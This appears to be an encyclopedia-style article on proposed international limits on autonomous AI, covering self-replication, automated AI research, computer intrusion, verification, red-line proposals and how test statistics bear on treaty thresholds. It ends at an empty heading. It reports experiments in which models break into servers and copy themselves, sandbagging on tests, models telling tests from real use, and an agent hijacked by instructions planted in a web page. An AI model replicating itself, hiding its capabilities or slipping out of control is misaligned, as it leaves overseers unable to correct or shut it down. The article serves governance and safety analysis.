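# International limits on dangerous autonomous AI capabilities and the investigation of serious breaches

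## What an international limit on autonomous AI is

An international limit on autonomous AI is an agreement among states to forbid or cap what AI systems can do without a person directing them. The proposals mostly concern systems that copy themselves to other computers, improve themselves or build their successors, or break into computers without permission. As of December 2026, no publicly known treaty contains such a limit. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which limits what AI systems can do. The idea of a limit comes from arms control, where states promise each other not to build or hold certain weapons and then have to work out how to check compliance. Software is harder to count than missiles, and much of the debate is about whether arms control methods can work for AI.

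### Agents and autonomy

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for giving a computer direct orders), whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Given a faulty program to repair, an agent may open the files, change the code, run it, read the error message and change the code again before anyone checks its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies the difference that matters for a treaty, which is that agents take actions that directly affect the systems they connect to.

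There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's focuses on the model directing its own process and tool use. People apply the word "agent" to a program that merely calls a tool, to one that pursues an objective over many steps, and to one that changes its behaviour over time. Researchers can work with this ambiguity, but a treaty needs more precision because a state accused of a breach will read the definition as narrowly as it can. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an agent as a system that carries out multi-step tasks with "relatively little human intervention", and an accused state would first dispute the meaning of "relatively".

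*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It illustrates the levels with one agent, keeping the model and tools the same, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, does the data analysis, leaves the reading to the agent, and can take over the agent's work at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the whole job, stopping to ask which literature to pursue, and the user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. Approvers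 and observers are even less involved.

On this account, autonomy is a choice that the developer makes, separate from how capable the model is. A crude agent that feeds sums to a calculator all day with nobody watching has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must ask before every action. A cap on autonomy alone would therefore be weak, since a developer could undo it in an afternoon by removing an approval step. A limit on autonomous capability covers what a system can do from start to finish without a person directing the steps, whether or not anyone currently lets it. A rule meant to keep a person involved also has to specify "human" approval rather than "user approval". Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, so under their definition one machine could satisfy a "user approval" rule by approving another machine's plan.

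### Weights, training and computing power

An agent runs on a model, which consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training, in which the model processes huge amounts of text and other data while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to what the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights on the internet, so almost anyone can download a copy.

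The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations every second would need nearly 3,200 years for that, so developers spread the work over many chips in data centres. Only a few organisations can afford this. Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

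FLOP totals measure the computation used to train a model, which is an imperfect guide to the model's ability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Still, the difference between training a model and copying one matters a great deal for any treaty. Training requires buildings, electricity and chips, which outsiders have some hope of counting, whereas copying requires only storage and a network connection.

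Supporters of international limits argue that the risks cross borders. The Singapore Consensus says that once a developer releases a model's weights, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and it estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 3 to 12 months. Agents act over the internet, so a country that bans a dangerous kind of agent can still be affected by one running elsewhere. Supporters also point to competition between developers and between states. One that holds back alone may lose its lead to a rival, whereas a common limit would hold the rival back too. Others doubt that such a limit would work, or that it is time for one. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Doubters add that a ban on something as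 easy to hide as a file may restrain only the honest, and that states outside the agreement would gain an advantage. The Singapore Consensus does not settle the question in favor of a treaty, since it argues for rivals to share safety research, outside sensitive intellectual property, and states that it is not a policy document.

### Company policy, national law and treaty

A rule against dangerous autonomous behaviour can be set at three levels. The lowest is a company's own policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Such a policy can be detailed and sincere, but the company that writes it also interprets it and can change it, and the policy does not bind competitors.

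A national legislature can require a developer to test its models, report incidents and open its records, and courts can fine a developer that refuses. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some voluntary practices into legal duties. A state can regulate the companies on its territory and, to some degree, foreign ones that sell there, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in another country.

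A treaty is an agreement between states and binds only those that join, so a company cannot, strictly speaking, violate one. Each member state therefore has to pass a law that forbids its developers to do what the treaty prohibits, name an authority to monitor them, and punish those that disobey. (Where the state itself runs the laboratory, the treaty can bind the laboratory's owner directly.) Even a well-drafted treaty can fail if an important state stays out, or if a member passes a weak law and never enforces it. When something goes wrong, other governments complain to the developer's government, which may know little more than they do.

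### The four links, on one example

An international limit on autonomous AI works only if it is defined, violations can be noticed, an inquiry can establish the facts, and a breach has consequences.

Suppose a developer in country A leaves an agent to finish a long programming job over a weekend. The agent copies its own weights, and the software that runs them, to a rented server in country B and starts the copy there. Nobody at the company asked it to do this. Both countries belong to a treaty that prohibits AI systems from copying themselves. This case is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

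Whether the copying violates the limit depends on the limit's wording. Engineers often move models between servers and may let an agent type the commands, so a ban on every copy would outlaw routine maintenance. The treaty needs a phrase such as "without authorisation by a responsible person", and it must settle whether a loose instruction to keep the job running no matter what amounts to authorisation. Definitions from elsewhere in the field do not quite fit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss, and an idle copy on a paid-for server may have caused none of them. A broader definition, which also counts any act outside the system's authorisation, would include it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a stricter test for loss of control,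 under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and here a technician in country B could switch the server off. Drafters could also prohibit the ability instead of the act, in which case the company broke the rule months earlier, when it trained a model that could do this.

Next, someone has to notice what has happened. Verification, the treaty lawyers' term for the means by which one party checks another, is limited in this case. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so an employee who reads the company's network records should notice an unusual transfer, provided the company keeps such records. The hosting firm in country B sees a new customer who uses a lot of computing power, as many customers do. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. If the agent's actions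 carried an identifier, the hosting firm could tell that its customer was a machine and whose it was. Without one, the company may be the only party that knows, and unless a law requires it to report, both governments may never find out.

If the company does report, its records prove that a copy left the building, but not why. An employee may have ordered it, an outsider may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a web page it read, or the agent's own steps may have led there without anyone ordering it. Investigators would want the agent's instructions, the log of its actions, the server's contents, and some assurance that the copy has not made further copies. Half of that evidence is in country A and half in country B, where officials from A have no authority unless B or the treaty grants it. A violation grave enough to call for an investigation from outside the company is a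 serious breach, and the treaty has to specify who leads the inquiry. Rerunning the agent in a laboratory may not show why the copy left either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) finds that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour in a reconstruction would prove little about the original incident.

The response to a breach comes in stages. Country B can order the hosting firm to wipe the server. Country A can fine the developer or suspend its permission to train new models, if A's law provides for either. If A shields the company because it regards it as a national asset, the case becomes a dispute between states, and the other members can use only the measures that the treaty or general international law allows. They might be able to restrict A's access to chips, or they might only be able to protest. A developer that expects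 no penalty also has little reason to keep the records on which everyone else depends.

### Lethal autonomous weapons

A separate and much older set of talks also uses the word "autonomous", but concerns lethal autonomous weapons. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular types of arms. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross describes these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The agent in the example above does neither. A drone with a simple program for recognising vehicles can be an autonomous weapon even though it could never copy itself, improve itself or break into a computer. The two subjects overlap where a military connects a general-purpose agent to a network that chooses targets, but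 a ban on either would not cover most of the other.

At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, but did not commit to binding rules (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). An expert group will recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, Anews, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and any one of them could have blocked a stronger text under the convention's consensus rule.

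The weapons talks have already run into a drafting problem that limits on AI agents would share. In September 2026 the expert group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that the word "capable" makes this definition broad. In a network where one sensor spots a candidate target, a second checks it and a third component fires, equipment that is not itself a weapon may fall under the definition merely because it could contribute to an attack. A prohibition on what an AI system is able to do, rather than what it has done, would be broad in the same way, and its drafters would have to specify which abilities they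 mean and how to measure them.

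## Which autonomous capabilities are considered dangerous, and how they are measured

Four abilities dominate the debate over what a treaty should limit: self-replication, automated AI research, breaking into computers without permission, and acquiring money or computing power. They are most dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can break into a server, or pay to rent one, has somewhere to put a copy of itself. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that loss of control would require an AI system to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, which systems at the time could not do. Several of the results below are more recent.

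*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it would do it unasked. In most of the tests below, testers instruct a model to do the dangerous thing and count how often it succeeds. A high score therefore shows that the model can do it, but not whether it would do it without the instruction.

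### Self-replication

An AI system replicates itself when it creates a separate, running copy with the same abilities, without human help. The copy needs the weights, the software that runs them, and a harness, the program that lets the model use tools. Once copies exist, switching off the original achieves little, because someone has to find and disable every copy. A person could release such a system on purpose, as criminals release computer worms, or an agent could start copying itself while doing another job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for self-replication by putting an agent in charge of a service while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of the service to free up machines. Copying itself is then one way for the agent to do its job.

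*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known early claim of AI self-replication. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave two open-weight models a command line and the instruction to replicate themselves "as a running instance on the local device". Alibaba's model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's in 5 of 10. In one failed trial, the system killed the process running its own model while trying to resolve a suspected conflict between programs. The team also showed a system copying itself just before a shutdown, although a person had written the code that detected the shutdown and ordered the copying.

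The title claims much more than the experiment showed. The agent started in the folder that held the model's files and faced no obstacles, and the task consisted of copying files and starting programs, which is routine for a system administrator. Air and colleagues object that earlier replication experiments gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. The Fudan work also did not demonstrate the full replication loop, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defended the claim by arguing that others had tested only separate subtasks, whereas the Fudan tests ran from start to finish. That distinction is fair, but the tests began on a machine the agent already controlled.

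The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took the subtask approach and included the steps that Fudan left out. Its benchmark has 20 tasks, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that a real attempt would require completing many steps in sequence undetected. It thought the models it tested were unlikely to manage this outside a controlled environment, and it had found no evidence of models spontaneously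 trying to replicate.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the steps together. They instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model | Working copies | Runs without a refusal | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
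| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 36 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Their scores therefore measure breaking in and installing a model, which is most but not all of self-replication. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In a separate demonstration, one of them spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

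Each target had a single easy flaw and no other defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved in the study, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server. But he pointed out that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades, and that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would attract attention.

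Smaller models would avoid much of that problem. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion weights, small by current standards, got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its historical rate. Small models replicating this way might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point from which to switch them off.

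*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (The Straits Times) reports that these tests were also simplified and left out some security steps. Critics cited in *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) add that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and they deny that the experiments show self-replication at all. If the copies depend on a model on another machine, switching that machine off would stop them.

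Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. But their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it predates the models with the highest scores in the table. The 2026 experiments show that a model can break into a poorly defended machine and leave a working copy there. It is still unknown whether the copy could survive once defenders started looking for it.

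### Automated AI research

AI systems already help build better AI systems, for example by writing and debugging the code for training runs. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that each version of Claude, the company's model, could then build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

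AI models that build their successors could cause harm by passing on their faults. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they pursue something their developers did not intend. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's concern that such faults could become more frequent and less well understood as models build models, until people lose control of the models. Available computing power would set the pace of progress, and human engineers would check work they no longer do themselves. The first state or company to automate AI development in this way might also pull far ahead of everyone else, which is a danger even if the models behave perfectly.

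The most quoted figures come from companies' accounts of their own work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers there ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research, since choosing the right experiment may take weeks of thought and only ten lines of code. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic offered a more direct measure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Such ratings may be good enough to spot a trend inside one company, but a developer facing a legal cap on the figure would have a strong incentive to define "led" narrowly.

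In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

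Outside evidence is more limited and less favorable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, which suggests that the weakness was in research rather than programming. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

Researchers can also check indirectly by seeing whether models improve by a growing margin each year, as they should if AI were greatly speeding up AI research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that progress sped up in 2024. Its September 2026 update shows no sign of a further acceleration, with growth of about 14 index points a year since September 2024, roughly the same as its earlier estimate of 15. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*,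 reads OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat. AI could still be contributing a lot while the pace stays steady, because further progress may be getting harder and AI's help may only be offsetting that.

### Unauthorised computer intrusion

Intrusion means entering a computer system, or going further into it, without the owner's permission. A criminal or hostile state could use an agent with this skill to attack many organisations at once. The agent could also use the skill to leave the machine its developer placed it on and take over others to run on. Security staff use the same skill every day, attacking their own employers' networks to find flaws before anyone else does, so a limit on it would also take a tool away from defenders.

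AISI tests the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", reproduces a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

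A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on the 32-step range is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, two equally capable versions, each with a true success rate of 45%, would differ by at least that much about 26% of the time. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, and so is the longer trend. AISI found in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling every few months, faster than its earlier estimate of roughly eight months, and that recent models had exceeded the previous trend.

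### Money and computing power

An agent that can obtain money or computing power no longer depends on its developer to keep it running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives that name to AI systems that can "economically sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement", and considers them a near-term possibility. It notes that users already have agents trade and do freelance work. Earning money is harmless in itself, but the concern is that a copy outside its developer's control could use the income to rent a new server whenever it lost the old one. Without income, the copy would stop running once nobody else was paying for its server.

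Models do best at these stages, which are measured mainly by AISI's replication tests. Bengio and colleagues reproduce AISI results in which even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both well behind the current frontier, scored highly on tasks for obtaining computing power. But these tasks are short, and a longer trial in 2025 went worse. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a safety firm, let a Claude model run a small office shop for about a month, setting prices and ordering stock. PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* reports that the model sold metal cubes at a loss without looking up their price, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and passed up offers far above the normal price of a drink. Staff also often tricked it early on. One employee got $200 out of it by insisting that it had already promised a discount, according to CBS News'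 *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

A model with money and instructions can easily buy a server, but the models of 2025 struggled to stay solvent for weeks among people trying to cheat them. Their losses are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which can work on a task for far longer. An agent that could break into computers would not need to earn money, because it could steal computing power.

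### Companies' own thresholds

Developers already set capability thresholds for some of these abilities in their safety policies, test each new model against them, and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, which is above "High". It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and began releasing Astra two days later. The classification limited who could use those abilities but did not stop OpenAI from building or selling the model, whereas an international prohibition might have.

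OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their thresholds for self-replication. Pan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's guidelines counted "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among the critical risks. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI later moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer holds up a release. They also report that Anthropic's policy at first required a higher tier of safeguards for models able to replicate, reduced this ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds for that tier in 2026. There is a case for this, since an agent that can copy itself but cannot hide or fund itself does little damage. But both companies relaxed their rules while the success rates measured by AISI rose steeply.

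### Why a test result may not support a legal limit

A test score depends on the model, its tools and the effort the testers put in. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, meaning the prompts and software around it, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that an unimproved one needed. Results from Pan and colleagues at Fudan also suggest that scaffolding matters. OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest level of self-replication risk, but the Fudan team got weaker models to self-replicate after adding more planning steps to the scaffold, though the easier task must have helped as well. A developer can therefore try to stay under a legal limit by putting little effort into its tests, or blame an outside tester's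 tools if that tester finds its model over the limit.

Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, and that its detection methods became less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. It had not caught any model sandbagging without being told to. The evidence on whether models know when they are being tested is mixed. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly tell tests from real use, but Uuk and colleagues judge the evidence up to mid-2025 to lean slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. They concede that more generous scoring could reverse that judgement. For a treaty, the developer's conduct may matter more than the model's. AISI reports that sandbagging is harder to detect when someone has trained a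 model to imitate a weaker one, which a state could do to hide a model's capabilities.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, they treated those systems as part of an exercise because their instructions described a simulation without internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

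More realistic tests would help, but they can only be so realistic. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed earned a high rating for how well its findings apply to the real world. The reviewers suggest that no responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could earn one. A fully realistic test of self-replication, for example, would mean releasing a self-replicating system onto the internet.

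Even when parties agree on a test, they can disagree about how to calculate the result. In the Palisade experiment, GPT-5.4 refused to take part in more than half of its runs, so its success rate is 33% if refusals are excluded and 15% if they are counted. Under a 20% limit, the treatment of refusals would decide whether the model was legal. Excluding them makes sense if the concern is that someone could steal the model's weights and remove its tendency to refuse, while counting them makes sense if the concern is the model as the company sells it.

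Small samples make these problems worse. Suppose a treaty bans any model that completes a certain attack in more than 30% of attempts, and a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, as Mythos Preview did on "Cooling Tower". The observed rate is exactly 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 6.7%, three or more successes in ten runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 65.2%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Ten runs therefore cannot show whether the model's true rate is above the limit.

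By the same standard, it would take at least seven successes in ten runs to show that a model is over the limit, since six still leave the lower end of the interval at 26%. No result from ten runs could show that a model is under the limit, because even ten failures leave the upper end at about 31%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%, and halving its width would take about four times as many runs. That is practical for a task of a few minutes but difficult for the takeover of a whole network. The drafters would therefore have to decide who has the burden of proof. A model that succeeds in six of ten runs would stay legal if inspectors had to prove that it was over the limit, while even a model that failed all ten would be banned if the developer had to prove that it was under.

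## Red lines: prohibiting what AI systems may do or be able to do

A red line is a prohibition that applies everywhere and without exception. It is stricter than the companies' thresholds, because a developer whose model crosses one of those usually adds safeguards and carries on. The idea comes from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), these treaties all treat some risks as intolerable, so states must ban the activity instead of managing it. Two main texts, one by scientists and one by campaigners, apply this idea to AI, and neither binds any government.

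### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China, the West and elsewhere to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, took part. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* also lists Stuart Russell of Berkeley among the signatories of the resulting statement. The scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials, who reacted enthusiastically according to the hosts' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

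IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines and leaves room for more:

- An AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems "of similar or greater abilities".
- It must not take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- It must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
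- It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, whereas the line on power concerns what it does. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the rule on copying without the words "be able to" and "and assistance". That version would allow a system that could copy itself but never did, and would require a person only to consent to a copy, not to help make it.

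The signatories also described how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the lines. Participants in a further dialogue in Venice that September worked on enforcement and also called for emergency preparedness, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

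### The Global Call

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the number later passed 300. The signatories include former presidents Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton.

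The text they signed names risks, such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of meaningful human control, but leaves it to governments to set the red lines. Examples of red lines appear only in the Q&A on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website, where the organisers state that the campaign does not endorse any specific line. Signatories therefore probably want red lines, but their signatures are poor evidence of which ones.

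Some of the examples restrict how people use AI. They would prohibit handing nuclear launch decisions to AI systems, for instance, or using AI for mass surveillance. Four others restrict the systems themselves:

- No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.
- No deployment of systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction.
- No development or deployment of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".
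- No development of systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control over them. The organisers call this the termination principle.

The rule on replication comes from the Beijing statement, but its wording is looser. The word "significantly" exempts small improvements, copying requires only a person's authorisation, and the rule does not mention new systems that a model builds.

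The termination principle comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018. The organisers summarise the principle as a duty to shut a system down once nobody can ensure human control. That duty falls on whoever runs the system, after something has gone wrong. The Call would bind the developer much earlier, by making it illegal to build a system without a working off switch. Inspectors could test the switch, but only on the copies they knew about. A system that had already placed a copy elsewhere could pass the test, so the termination principle depends on an effective rule against replication.

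### Criteria for a workable line

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, nine members of a Forum council on AI, including Russell, proposed three criteria for a red line. It should be clear, with the prohibited behaviour well defined and measurable. Violations should be obviously unacceptable because they cause severe harm and go against common norms. The line should also be universal, applying in every context and country and at all times. The members add that complying should take real effort, because a rule that developers could satisfy with a simple filter on a model's outputs would do little to make them build safer systems.

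They list nine possible lines without advocating any, and concede that several fail their own criteria. For example, whether an answer amounts to advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user intends and already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. The list includes self-replication and breaking into computers, but not self-improvement. Self-improvement would do badly on the first two criteria, because there is no agreed measure of it and few people would object to a program that makes its own code run faster.

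*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer for the campaign, proposes clarifying a red line by describing behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. It presents power-seeking as a difficult case, because an agent that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its user's task. It suggests self-replication would be easier, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But its definition of self-replication also includes a system "improving itself", which is much harder to identify.

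### Bans on conduct, capability and release

A treaty could prohibit AI systems from copying themselves, prohibit systems that are able to copy themselves, or prohibit the release of a system until its developer has shown that it will not copy itself. These bans require different evidence and take effect at different times.

| | Ban on conduct | Ban on capability | Ban on release without proof of safety |
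|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | The system copied itself without authorisation | The developer built a system that could | The developer released a system without showing that it would not |
| Evidence | Logs, network records, the contents of servers | Results of capability tests | A safety case: a structured argument backed by evidence |
| Takes effect | After the act | Once a test reveals the ability, which may be during training | Before release |
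| Main gap | The first violation may be irreversible | Testers may fail to bring out the ability | The developer can use the system internally |

National rules mostly apply only after someone misuses a system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union. It found that prohibitions on what people do with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do, and concluded that enforcement therefore "waits on harm". Acting after the harm is tolerable for fraud, where a court can order compensation, but a fine would not bring back a copy of a system that had spread to servers around the world. The campaign's explainer uses this point to argue that developers should have to prove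 compliance in advance.

A ban on capabilities takes effect earlier than a ban on actions, but it depends on tests whose results vary with the testers' tools and effort, so its drafters would have to specify both.

A ban on release avoids part of this difficulty by placing the burden of proof on the developer. It is modelled on nuclear power, where operators must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before running a plant. It is doubtful that AI developers could show anything similar, and even the explainer's answer is that they "probably" cannot. Suppose a regulator tolerated one violation in a million tasks. A system exactly at that limit would still complete three million test tasks without a violation about 5% of the time, so a perfect record over that many tasks would be only just convincing. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, but in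 practice people deliberately search for the rare prompt that makes a system misbehave.

A ban on release would leave a serious gap for automated AI research, because it would not cover a model used only inside a company, even if that model was building its own successor. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that can do such research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep these systems internal and only a fifth expected a public release.

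### Four hard cases for the self-improvement clause

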